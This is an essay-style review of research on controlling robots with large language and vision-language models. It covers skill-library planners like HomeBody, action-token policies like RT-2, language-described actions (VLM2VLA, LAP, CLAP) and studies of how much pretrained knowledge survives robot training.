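Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, applied the division of labour to a Unitree G1 humanoid, with GPT-6 Astra as the planner. The HomeBody team, from Caltech and Stanford, asked whether a robot with a good enough planner still needs a learned middle network like Figure's System 1, and used five ready-made skills instead:

- navigate to a place on the map
- pick up an object
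- place it at a chosen point
- open a drawer
- pick something out of an open drawer

These skills contained much of the physical know-how before the robot started on any task. To open a drawer, for example, the robot lines itself up with the handle, hooks it and walks backward. Astra did not have to work out these steps, or even to have learned them. When Astra calls for a grasp, other software computes the grasp pose and plans the arm's path. The skills also correct small errors and send the outcome to Astra, which can then change its plan.

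SayCan's 551 skills include "pick up the apple" and "pick up the sponge" as separate skills. HomeBody has only five, but its planner marks an object in the camera image, and the same skill fetches whichever object is marked. In principle, this lets one skill cover anything the hand can hold, and lets the robot benefit from a better vision model without retraining. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) handles walking similarly. Its model points to a destination on an overhead picture, and a navigation controller finds the path and avoids obstacles. A point in an image can specify a location far more precisely than a phrase like "near the sink", so these planners are no longer limited to what they can describe in words.

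Astra made the other decisions. It first chose where the robot should go to look around the kitchen, and built a simulated copy of the room from the recordings. In one demonstration, someone then asked for all the coffee bags to go in the middle and the spoiled milk and juice cartons in the bin. The task took repeated trips, and Astra had to keep track of what was already done.

In the other demonstration, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to fetch it and throw out a bad carton. The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used stored images to identify which drawer it was in. The robot opened the drawer, handed over the medicine and threw out the carton.

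The kitchen was unfamiliar in that the team had no training data from it, but the robot had mapped it before receiving a task. Huh and colleagues show the two tasks in videos but give no success rates, so the robot might nearly always succeed at them, or it might have succeeded once after many attempts. With five skills that each succeed 95% of the time, a twenty-step clean-up would usually fail without retries.

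The robot was also slow, and part of the clip of it taking something from a drawer runs at 14 times normal speed. According to a Chinese press report, 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026), the skills run on a laptop while Astra runs remotely, and the robot pauses between skills while Astra reasons. These pauses do little harm beyond the delay, because they come when the robot can safely stand still. A pause of the same length halfway through a grasp could make the robot drop the object.

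### Why people still hold the view

Speed is the most common reason. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra will not "just take over everything" in robotics because it is too slow and does not react well enough to sudden changes. It is also far too large to run on board a robot, which would probably still need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

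Astra's slow inference supports this view for now. A single inference takes 18.56 seconds, according to the Chinese outlet 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). In that time, a robot that takes 50 commands a second needs about 930 of them. The article compares this with a BMW production line where a robot has 37 seconds to load each part, enough for Astra to make about two decisions. When someone had Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

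Han Zheng, who heads a Chinese robotics start-up, emphasises reliability. He expects general models to interpret the surroundings, reason and break tasks into steps, while lower-level models grasp, move and insert. He told a conference in Shanghai in September that the lower-level skills must both cope with new objects and succeed nearly every time (母, 2026, *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*). If they cope with many objects but often fail, even an excellent plan will fail when the robot carries it out. SayCan's drawers are a good example of this arithmetic, which is the same as above.

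At the same conference, Shi Ye of ShanghaiTech University compared GPT-6 to a very capable "system architect", who can divide up a task and call on the right tools without having mastered the physical work. Both men have a commercial interest in this view, since each founded a company in the field and a general model that could do everything would hurt their businesses, but anyone can check their claims about failure rates by measuring them.

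Engineers can also improve each half separately. SayCan completed more tasks when the team swapped in a better language model, and adding drawer skills did not make it worse at anything else. Someone who wants to know why the robot did something can read the plan. When a single network turns images into movements, it is much harder to tell whether the robot failed because it misunderstood the request or because its grip slipped.

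The speed argument shows that something fast has to run close to the motors, but not that this part must have learned its skills separately or that the division will be permanent. Future general models may be much quicker, or their developers may train small, fast versions of them. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to do both the reasoning and the movement well.

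### What would count against the view

Language models can produce movements, which refutes the simplest form of the view. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that by November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes when controlling a simulated humanoid, though no model got any laundry into the washing machine. On 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot, scores for direct control rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026).

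Defenders could reply that other software still computes the joint angles in these tests, so another system is doing the moving. But counting that software would make the view almost impossible to refute. Computing joint angles from a gripper position is routine geometry and involves no knowledge of how to hold a pen or open a drawer. The view is only interesting if the lower layer supplies skill that the general model lacks, and robots work better with that layer than without it.

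Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, has some evidence that language models may not have to leave movement to other systems. He had GPT-6 Astra control a two-armed robot in several ways, with 20 scenes per test. In the easier test, the robot had to put the only object on the table into the only container. Astra succeeded in 25% of scenes when it chose from a set of predefined motions using text descriptions. In the harder test, the robot had to find a named object among three and put it into the right one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of scenes when it steered the motion itself.

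In a third arrangement, closer to traditional engineering, Astra wrote a program in advance that detected objects and planned the arm's path. The program scored 60% on the easier test and 30% on the harder one. It failed almost every time on oddly shaped objects such as clamps because it had to provide for every case beforehand, whereas a model that watches the task as it happens can adjust to them.

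The gap between 25% and 90% is too large to be luck, even with 20 scenes, and the higher score was on the harder test. But the gap may reflect the quality of that particular library of motions, since Astra could do badly with a poor one, or how much the text descriptions left out. Each episode of direct steering also cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the setup to cope with Astra's delays.

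To settle this, someone would need to have the same general model control the same arm under the same time limit, once through a well-made skill library and once directly. In some of the tasks, objects should move or slip, so that slowness hurts performance. If direct control finished as many tasks at a similar cost, there would be little reason to build the library. If it did as well only when the objects stayed still, Shen would be right about the robots that matter most in practice, at least until the models became faster.

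## The view that general training can produce movement itself

A third view is that movement is one more kind of output a general model can learn, as language models learned to write French or Python. When an LLM planner calls a skill, what it has learned about pens can affect the gripper only through the name of the step. If one network both interprets the request and moves the arm, anything it has learned could in principle affect the movement.

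Supporters disagree about how much robot training such a network needs. Some think that general training gives it a head start but that it still has to learn from demonstrations. Others think a good enough general model could control a robot without any robot training.

### Gripper movements as tokens

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or numbers. To make movement fit this format, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 equal bins and numbered them. In one of their examples, the instruction is "I'm hungry." The model writes a short plan, to pick up a chocolate bar, and then the movement:

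1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255

The first number, 1, is a flag that controls whether the robot stops. The next three numbers shift the gripper, the three after that rotate it, and the last sets how far it opens. If each range is centred on zero, 128 means almost no movement, so here the gripper shifts only slightly and turns a little more. The robot makes this movement and takes a new image, and the model then outputs the next eight numbers.

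Brohan and colleagues built RT-2 from two existing vision-language models. One already had a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so they used those tokens to stand for the action bins. In the other, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens for this purpose. They phrased each robot task as a question about a picture, asking what action the robot should take, so that moving the arm took the same form as the question-answering the models had already learned.

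The training mix included the original web data, mostly pictures with captions or questions, alongside the robot demonstrations. This raised the largest model's success rate in unfamiliar conditions by about ten percentage points over training on robot data alone, probably because the model forgot less of its earlier training. The demonstrations came from 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months and covered seven skills, such as picking things up and opening drawers.

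The main comparison was with RT-1, an earlier policy that learned from the same demonstrations but had no such web training.

| Success rate (2023) | RT-1 | RT-2, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the robot data | 92% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32% | 62% |
| Instructions that need knowledge from the web | 17% | 60% |

The last row includes instructions such as "move banana near the sum of two plus one" and "move coke can to taylor swift", which had no counterpart in the robot data. RT-1 was also about a thousand times smaller, so size could explain part of the gap. But a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained from scratch scored 9% in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 44% when it started from the pretrained model.

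Brohan and colleagues report that web training made no difference on familiar tasks and taught the robot no new motions. RT-2 did badly at wiping with a towel, folding and grasping things by the handle. A smaller version, trained to push blocks around a table, went to the right object when asked to push a pen, but the pen rolled off the table. The team thought the robot learned no new motions because the demonstrations covered too few skills.

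Google's *Speaking robot*, the public announcement of RT-2, gave the model more credit, saying it had some idea of how to throw away trash "even though it's never been trained to take that action." The two accounts are compatible, because throwing away a banana peel can consist of picking it up and placing it in a container, and the demonstrations covered both. Web data had to supply only the knowledge that a peel is trash.

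### Movements in ordinary words

Training a model to output bare numbers can damage abilities it already had. The model underlying OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model, scored 42.5% on a test of reading text in pictures before robot training and zero afterward. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute the loss to a mismatch between the sentences the model had learned to write and the action tokens, which had no meaning in its earlier training. They propose rewriting the robot data to look more like ordinary text.

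In their system, VLM2VLA, the model writes a subtask, then a rough direction such as "move down and slightly forward", and then the distances in ordinary digits. Google's Gemini model produced the training text by splitting recorded demonstrations into steps and describing each one. Because this text resembled what the model already wrote, the team could train the model with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Hancock reports in *From Vision-Language Models to Robot Control* that the trained model kept over 85% of the original's performance on twelve tests of image understanding.

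To check whether the wording mattered, the team trained an otherwise identical version that used ten of the model's least likely tokens instead of the digits 0 to 9. Both versions then had to pick up whatever lay above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character absent from the robot data. The version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of trials and the other in 30%. With thirty trials each, the gap is probably real but could be anywhere from about 6 to 54 points.

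The two versions did about equally well on the image tests, so forgetting does not explain the gap. Instead, the version with arbitrary tokens made less use of its knowledge when moving the arm.

OpenVLA almost never succeeded at the Ash Ketchum task, but it was the best at simply picking up a carrot, probably because it had trained on far more robot data. VLM2VLA was also slow, typically taking 6.1 seconds to produce each batch of movements. It could not rotate the gripper, so it could not have turned a pen upright to fit a holder.

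*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) avoided both limits and used much larger robot datasets. Language-Action Pretraining, its method, describes each short stretch of recorded movement in a phrase that follows a fixed template, such as "move forward 5 cm" or "tilt forward 30 degrees". Software writes these phrases from the recorded positions, so nobody has to label anything. A 3-billion-parameter vision-language model learns to predict them, while a smaller attached network learns to produce the motion itself.

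The model writes sentences only during training, where they shape what the larger network learns. When the robot is running, the smaller network controls the arm at 25 steps a second, using the larger network's internal representations.

The team tested the model on three arms it had not been trained on: two other makes, and a Franka arm with a different gripper and camera position. There were two tasks per arm, with twenty trials of each, including pulling a tissue from a box and pouring from a bowl. The model completed 52% on average. The best version with the same network and data but a different way of representing movement completed about half that. Publicly released models, including OpenVLA and the company Physical Intelligence's π0.5, scored zero.

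Sentences like "move left 5 cm" may have helped because they mean the same thing for any robot arm. But some of the models that scored zero also described movement by the gripper's position, so shared coordinates alone are not enough. Zha and colleagues think the sentences also kept the model closer to its original training, so it lost less of what it had learned about images and objects.

"Zero-shot" here means only that the arm was new. The model had already learned from recordings of many other robots doing similar things. It transferred skill from one robot to another, with language as the common description, rather than learning to pull a tissue from text alone.

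### Knowledge or format

Words may have worked better because the model already knew something useful about movement and words let it use this knowledge. It is also possible that words are just easier to learn as a code, and that all the skill came from the demonstrations.

The most direct evidence comes from *CLAP* (Ishitoya, Siburian and colleagues, 2026). Its model writes a sentence such as "move forward 3 cm, tilt right 1 degree, close gripper" before the exact numbers, so the sentence can guide the numbers. The baseline, VLA-0, writes only the numbers. Both started from the same 2-billion-parameter model and trained on the same data for the same number of steps. In two other versions, the team replaced the sentence with a string of random words about as long, or with a list of distances such as "dx: +6.2, dy: -2.1". They tested all four versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop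 tasks.

| What the model writes before the numbers | All tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VLA-0) | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| Random words | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| List of distances | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| Sentence | 90.8% | 82.0% |

The sentence added 14.9 points, but the list of distances, which contains hardly any language, added 12.8. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from summarizing the whole movement before filling in the details. Ishitoya and colleagues attribute the gain to the meaning of the movement expressed in natural language. This explanation fits the longest tasks, where the sentence beat the list by 7.6 points, better than it fits the overall result.

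Plain numbers may also just take longer to learn. The original VLA-0, which used a different model and trained for much longer, scored 94.7% on the same benchmark without writing any sentences. Writing the sentence first may have helped the model reach similar performance with less training.

The team also changed the tasks after training. When they reworded the instructions, the model with sentences succeeded in 77% of trials, compared with 59% for the baseline. When they moved the objects, the model with sentences succeeded in less than 3%. A model that had learned a general way to reach for things shouldn't fail almost every time because a bowl is somewhere else. This one had probably learned paths specific to the scenes in its training, and the sentences did little to change that.

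On a real arm, with 120 demonstrations, the sentence raised success from 15% to 60%, or from 3 to 12 successes out of 20. The model had seen the objects and layouts in training, so we can learn little from this about new movements.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and removed the images. They suspected that ordinary robot training teaches a policy to follow the image and largely ignore the instruction. A conventionally trained policy moved in the instructed direction 98% of the time when the image matched the instruction. When they gave it an image from a recording of the opposite movement, this fell to 35%, which is worse than chance.

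They therefore cut 9,560 demonstrations into about 33,000 short segments and described each in words, such as "lower the object downward toward the target". A 1-billion-parameter model learned to produce each movement from the words and the robot's own position, without images. They then trained it on ordinary demonstrations of the test tasks, with images. For comparison, they trained one copy on the same segments with images, another on a mixture of both, and another on the test tasks alone.

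| Pretraining | MetaWorld (simulated) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| Segments with images | 79.8% | 48.3% |
| Segments without images | 83.0% | 81.7% |
| Mixture of both | 87.5% | 83.3% |

The real tasks suited this method especially well. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or set a drink in one of nine squares. The scene looked the same whichever target the instruction named, so a policy that didn't use the instruction could pick the right one only by chance. The 33-point advantage over pretraining with images might be much smaller in a task where the scene makes the goal obvious, and on MetaWorld it was only about three points.

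Lin and colleagues make a good case that robot policies often use instructions poorly and that better training data can correct this. But the model learned how to move an arm in response to "lower" from instructions paired with recorded movements, and a written description of a task includes no such recordings.

Knowledge and format partly overlap as explanations, though. A sentence is easier to learn than arbitrary tokens partly because the model already knows that left is the opposite of right and that 5 is more than 4. The comparison in VLM2VLA suggests that this knowledge matters, since replacing familiar digits with meaningless tokens halved the success rate. So knowledge of directions, quantities and the identity of objects does transfer. But all of these results could occur even if the model didn't know how to hold or push anything before it saw demonstrations.

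Repeating the comparison with a network that has had no language training would help separate the explanations further. If sentences helped that network just as much, they would be useful mainly as a good code. If they helped only the pretrained network, its knowledge of language would explain part of the benefit.

### General models without robot demonstrations

All five of these systems trained on robot data, so they support only the claim that general training gives a head start. The bolder claim, that general training can produce movement itself, gained support after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026. Xu Huazhe, who teaches at Tsinghua University and founded a robotics company, describes Astra as giving instructions like "move the hand 2 cm to the right", then moving the hand a little further forward if it misses. These instructions closely resemble the sentences in Language-Action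 Pretraining, but the user doesn't have to train Astra on demonstrations first.

Xu's team split the bottom of a flower's stem so that it would not fit into a vase, then gave Astra the flower to put in. According to 数智前线, Astra pinched the two halves together and pushed the stem in. Xu credits Astra's understanding of three-dimensional space, which he thinks is already enough for many tasks in which nothing moves by itself. This comes closer to supporting the bolder claim than anything RT-2 did, because the movement solved a problem that the team had devised. But it is a single anecdote, and Astra's training data may have included people doing something similar.

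In a comment to Williams published on October 1, 2026, Chong Zhang said only that a single model for reasoning and movement is possible. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, goes further. In two public appearances in mid and late October 2026, he said his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough. He said a GPT model could control a robot well enough to find a palette, change paints and clean the brushes, even though Unitree had done no training of its own.

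Wang expects that robots may be able to tidy a room on request by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He also predicted that GPT-7 would arrive in 2027 and might completely solve embodied intelligence, the ability to perceive and act through a body. He has a commercial interest in this, since Unitree is known mainly for its robot bodies, which would be worth more if a general model could run them. We also cannot infer from Unitree's lack of training what robot data, if any, OpenAI used.

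Other roboticists drew different conclusions from the same model. Chen Boyuan, who founded a Chinese start-up, found that GPT-6 could take 40 minutes to an hour to pick up a cup, and argues that robots need their own foundation model. In a survey of more than 100 researchers at a robotics conference in Pittsburgh that autumn, about a third reportedly said robotics research was over. The largest group saw large models as a useful tool.

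### What should follow if the view is right

If general training can produce movement itself, a better general model should control a robot better as soon as someone connects it, without new demonstrations for each task. Direct-control scores rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra within two months, as this view predicts. The rise would be weaker evidence if OpenAI had trained the newer model on similar robot tasks in the meantime.

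The evidence from models that train on robot data is more mixed. RT-2 improved from 44% to about 62% in unfamiliar conditions when it grew from 5 to 55 billion parameters. With Language-Action Pretraining, errors in predicting recorded movements kept falling as the model grew from 4 to 27 billion parameters, while a version that used compressed action codes stopped improving. But Ishitoya and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter model scored 84.9%, compared with 90.8% for the 2-billion one. Without the sentences, the larger model scored only 64.2%. The researchers suspect that brief training on bare numbers does more damage to larger models. If so, improvements in general models will carry over to robots only when the robot training does not damage them, which is an argument for direct control.

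The bolder claim also conflicts with Brooks's argument, which implies that better general models will do little to help robots handle plugs and matches. If Wang is right, robots should get better at these tasks too, perhaps with some delay. Wang's version is easy to check because he gives dates. If GPT-7 is out and robots still need hundreds of demonstrations before they can tidy an unfamiliar room, he was wrong at least about the timing.

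## What robot policies gain from vision-language pretraining

Testing whether general training helps a robot policy learn is easier than testing whether that training alone can produce movement, because researchers can compare a policy that starts from a vision-language model (VLM) with one that starts from random weights. The RT-2 paper made this comparison with only one model. Later studies have compared many VLMs and examined how much of their knowledge remains after robot training.

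### Nine models and one recipe

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) turned nine VLMs into robot policies in the same way. The team came from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, which makes six of the nine models. They added one token to the end of each model's input, and a small network converted the model's internal representation of that token into a short series of movements. This increased the parameter count by less than 1%, so any differences between the policies should come mostly from the VLMs.

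Each policy received one camera image and the instruction. The team left out the robot's joint positions, so that a policy could not learn its movements from those instead of from the image. They trained all of the parameters separately for each of three simulators:

- In Calvin, the policy learns in three scenes and then attempts chains of five tasks in a fourth scene with different colours. Its score is the average number of tasks it completes in a row, from 0 to 5.
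- For SimplerEnv, the policy learns from recordings of a real arm and then attempts four tasks in simulation, such as picking up a carrot and stacking cubes.
- From Libero, the team used the ten longest tabletop tasks.

They did not test any of the policies on a real robot, because such trials are slow and other groups cannot easily reproduce them.

### Starting from scratch

The team also trained three of the networks from random weights, with the same demonstrations and settings. Their scores on Calvin fell from 3.5–4.1 tasks to 1.1–1.8, and the success rate on SimplerEnv fell from about 50% to about 16%.

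*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Without pretraining, its success rate fell from 92.4% to 66.6% on Libero and from 49.5% to 20.3% on RoboCasa, where a simulated humanoid does household tasks with both arms.

Pretraining is therefore a large advantage when robot data and training time are limited. But neither team gave the untrained networks extra training, and a network with billions of random weights has to learn to see and to follow instructions from the demonstrations alone, so the gap might shrink with more data. The untrained networks also lacked pretraining on both images and text, so these results don't show how much the text contributed.

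### Question-answering and control

Results from only one of the three simulators in *VLM4VLA* support the idea that a more knowledgeable VLM makes a better robot policy. We would expect that relationship if the robot draws on its VLM's knowledge.

| Starting model | Parameters of the policy | Calvin (0–5) | SimplerEnv | Libero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.142 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
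| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.075 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.3 billion | 4.057 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.035 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 billion | 3.943 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 3.8 billion | 3.856 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 billion | 3.506 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.0 billion | 3.406 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.096 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

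The policy built on KosMos-2, a small 2023 model that is good at locating objects named in text, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. Zhang and colleagues compared each policy's score with its VLM's results on general tests, mostly questions about images. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on Libero, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none.

The Calvin correlation mostly reflects a difference between model families. All six Qwen models beat the other three, but among the Qwen models the smallest did best. The team also had to estimate the general ability of KosMos-2 and the PaliGemma models from narrower tests, and lowered their scores to compensate.

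The SimplerEnv ranking also depends heavily on chance. Each score comes from 96 trials, so chance alone could move it by about ten points either way. KosMos-2 leads because of the cube-stacking task, where it succeeded in 7 of 24 trials and none of the Qwen models succeeded at all. Without that task, it would have come fifth. With only nine models, correlations of −0.36 and −0.19 are also too uncertain to rule out a moderate positive relation. The study does show that choosing the VLM with the best answers is not a reliable way to get the best robot policy.

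### The part that needs the most retraining

To find out which parts of a VLM have to change during robot training, the team froze (kept fixed) the weights of either the vision encoder, which turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model, or the word embeddings, which do the same for words. The table gives the success rates on SimplerEnv, with the results from random weights for comparison.

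| Starting model | Everything trained | Word embeddings frozen | Vision encoder frozen | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 48.0% | 46.9% | 24.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 46.8% | 49.0% | 25.5% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 55.3% | 52.3% | 13.3% | 14.5% |

Freezing the vision encoder lowered scores by 21 to 42 points. PaliGemma did no better with its pretrained vision encoder frozen than with no pretraining, and on Calvin it did worse (0.5 tasks versus 1.1). The pretrained encoder was a valuable starting point, but it was nearly useless for control until it was fine-tuned on robot data.

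Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision is the main bottleneck and language is less critical. Their evidence is strong for vision but weaker for language. Word embeddings are only the input to the language part of the model, and the rest of that part kept training even when they were frozen. Freezing also preserves what the embeddings have already learned. If it barely hurts performance, the pretrained embeddings were already good enough for these tasks, but they may still be important.

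Unfamiliarity with simulated scenes can't fully explain why the vision encoder needs retraining. Researchers trained a Qwen model to predict a robot's actions from the real-robot recordings behind SimplerEnv, then built a policy from the model and kept its vision encoder frozen. The policy succeeded in 45.7% of trials when the encoder had been free to change during the first step, and in 28.0% when it had not. That step used only real images, so the improvement didn't come from exposure to simulated ones.

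The team's explanation is that describing a picture and acting on it require different visual information. Describing a scene requires recognizing that there is a spoon on the table, but picking the spoon up requires knowing precisely where the handle is. This is plausible, but the encoder may also have benefited from seeing more pictures of that robot and its table. Training the encoder on captions of the same recordings, without the actions, would show how much the actions mattered.

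### Teaching the model about robots first

Many developers try to prepare a VLM for control by first training it on questions about space, objects and robots. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of this training, including pointing at objects, judging distances and producing depth maps. In one set of questions, the VLM sees a robot at work, for example about to flip a switch, and has to pick which of several coloured arrows shows the direction the robot will move next.

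Training on that set improved the model's results on similar questions by 60%, but its score on Calvin fell from 3.86 to 3.76. The Calvin score fell after each of the seven kinds of training, by 0.01 to 0.18. Changing the learning rate alone moved scores by up to 0.07, so the smaller drops may not be due to the training.

Lin, Huang and colleagues tried a similar set of seven kinds of training on three simulators and got more varied results. With a simple network producing the movements, all seven helped on Libero, by up to 4 points. All seven hurt on SimplerEnv, by up to 8 points, and made little difference on RoboCasa. Practice at locating named objects was the most dependable. The researchers suggest that extra training helps when it addresses whatever limits the robot in a given test. This explanation fits the results, but they proposed it after seeing them, so it still needs to be tested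 on predictions made in advance.

The training method also mattered. One version of the model was trained with LoRA to locate objects, which left most of the original weights unchanged, while another had all its weights retrained. The fully retrained version did better on the new questions, scoring 6.8 out of 10 against 5.6, but it lost about 18 points on general tests of image understanding. It also made a worse policy, averaging 68.8% success, compared with 73.2% for the LoRA version and 71.4% for the model with no extra training.

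These figures suggest that something in a VLM's general training is useful for control and that narrow training can destroy it. A further test scaled the changes made by LoRA up and down. On Libero, success rose from 92.4% without the changes to 95.6% at normal strength, but fell to 92.7% at double strength, which removed almost all the benefit of the specialised training.

### Learning from words and robots together

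Another option is to keep training the policy on images and text while it learns from robot data, as RT-2's developers did. The largest comparison of such methods is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), by Lin, Arora and colleagues, most of whom work at the Toyota Research Institute. They trained 89 policies and ran 58,000 trials in simulation and 2,835 on a real two-armed robot.

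The baseline policy started from PaliGemma 2 and was trained only on 523 hours of recordings from the robot it was meant to control. The study then added other kinds of data, including questions about images, written descriptions of the robot's movements, recordings of other robots, and videos of people at work.

None of these kinds of data made a statistically significant difference on tasks the policy had trained on. But image questions, written descriptions and recordings of other robots all helped it cope with changes in lighting and colour, with new tasks and with new instructions. For example, someone might ask the real robot for "writing tools" when they wanted it to pick up pens. With all the useful data combined, the policy succeeded at 72.6% of the new simulated tasks, which the team reports as a 36.4% improvement over the baseline.

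The team used the human videos in two ways. In one, a VLM described the videos and the policy learned from the descriptions. In the other, a separate network turned the motion into learned codes without words. The descriptions helped the policy generalise, while the codes helped only when the policy had little robot data. This is fairly direct evidence that language adds something useful, although the descriptions may also have passed on some of what the VLM that wrote them knew about the videos' content.

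These results seem to contradict *VLM4VLA*. The Toyota team's image questions came partly from RoboPoint, a collection of pointing exercises that slightly lowered the Calvin score when Zhang and colleagues used it. Timing does not fully explain the difference, because the Toyota team saw a benefit even when they used the image questions only before the robot training. The tests may explain more, since Calvin changes the colours but keeps the tasks, while many of the Toyota team's new tasks required knowing what things are, such as telling fruit from vegetables. The two teams also started from different models.

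### What the policy still knows

A robot that puts the wrong object in a box may have forgotten what the right one looks like, or it may have recognised the right one and failed to grasp it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?*, designed a test called GrinningFace to separate these failures. The robot has to place a cube on one of three printed emojis, which the instruction describes in words. Emojis are common on the web but almost absent from robot data, so a policy that picks the right one is probably using what its VLM learned. The team split success into two parts:

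overall success = execution × recognition

Execution is the share of trials in which the cube ends up on any emoji, and recognition is the share of those trials in which that emoji is the correct one. If a robot places the cube on an emoji in 90% of trials and chooses the correct one in half of those, its overall success rate is 45%.

The main policy followed the design of π0, the predecessor of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. Its VLM described about 89% of the test emojis well enough for another program to match each description to the right emoji. The team gave the policy broad robot training and then demonstrations with a different set of emojis. They simplified the task for a real arm, which only had to move to the right emoji and close its gripper. The table shows the results for emojis not in the demonstrations.

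| Training method (real arm) | Reached any emoji | Chose the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| No broad robot training | 28 of 30 | 20 of 28 |
| Extra practice at naming emojis | 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The standard policy moved perfectly but chose among the emojis no better than chance, which would be 10 out of 30. During robot training, it learned to reach for the emojis but lost, or stopped using, the ability to tell them apart.

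Training the model to name emojis restored most of this ability, but the training used printed emojis on the same kind of table, so it closely resembled the test. Training it to name emojis in plain images did not improve recognition. The knowledge seems to have been useful only after the model was trained on it in the scene where the robot would need it.

Skipping the broad robot training also preserved more recognition, but made movement slower to learn. In simulation, a policy that started directly from the VLM needed about 20,000 training steps to learn to pick up and place the cube, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a policy that had robot training first. At least in this task, the movement skill came from robot data and the ability to choose came from the VLM.

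*Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 12 subjects with a benchmark called Act2Answer. The robot receives an instruction such as "Put the cube on the more smiling person" and answers by placing the cube on one of two pictures, so random choice gives 50%. The clearest comparison is between OpenVLA and Prismatic, the VLM that OpenVLA came from, which answered similar questions in words. Magma is another robot policy, whose developers trained it on images and text along with robot data.

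| Subject | Prismatic, in words | OpenVLA, with the cube | Magma, with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Shapes | 85% | 64% | 81% |
| Emotions | 82% | 48% | 72% |
| Telling the time | 96% | 49% | 77% |
| Plants and animals | 82% | 52% | 77% |
| Celebrities | 99% | 50% | 94% |

OpenVLA's high score on colours shows that it could follow the request and place the cube, so poor motor control can't explain its lower scores on other subjects. It could no longer use most of Prismatic's knowledge to guide its movements. Magma kept far more, which suggests that continued training on images and text preserves knowledge. But the two policies differ in many other ways, and InternVLA-M1, whose training also mixed in image and text data, scored close to chance on most subjects.

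The same benchmark also shows that comparing a policy with a VLM can be misleading. PaliGemma, the VLM that π0 was built from, scored about 50% on every subject when it answered in words, including 47% on colours. But π0 scored 86% on colours with the cube. PaliGemma probably knew the colours but could not answer questions in words, so its low scores on other subjects don't show what knowledge π0 could have lost in robot training. On counting, the best VLM scored only 65%, so the policies' failures there are mostly not a result of robot training.

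### Forgotten or unused

Knowledge that no longer affects a robot's movements may still be inside the network. Kachaev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the network's internal activity, one layer at a time. In the VLM part of OpenVLA, the best classifier was right 68.7% of the time on average, although the policy chose at about chance on the same kinds of question. The classifiers did best on the middle layers and worse towards the layers that produce movement.

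For π0, the best result from many layers fell from 65.0% in the VLM part to 55.4% in the action expert, the smaller network that generates the movements. Choosing the best layer makes these figures somewhat optimistic. Still, they suggest that part of the problem is that the policy fails to use knowledge it has, which may be easier to fix than lost knowledge.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, identify the way developers attach the action expert as a likely cause. They work at Physical Intelligence, which developed π0. The model's action expert starts from random weights, so its movements are badly wrong at first. Training corrects these errors by adjusting the weights of the whole system, including the VLM's, which can damage what the VLM had learned. In one example, someone told π0 to put a spoon in a bin and it grabbed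 a piece of rubbish instead.

Freezing the VLM would prevent this damage, but in their tests a policy with a frozen VLM never succeeded. Lin, Huang and colleagues found that the outcome depends on how much the network added to produce movements can learn. With a frozen VLM, a small network succeeded in about 1% of trials on Libero. A larger one, similar to π0's, succeeded in 43.8%, less than half the rate the same design reached when the VLM was also trained. A VLM thus seems to contain information useful for movement, but not in a form a robot can use directly.

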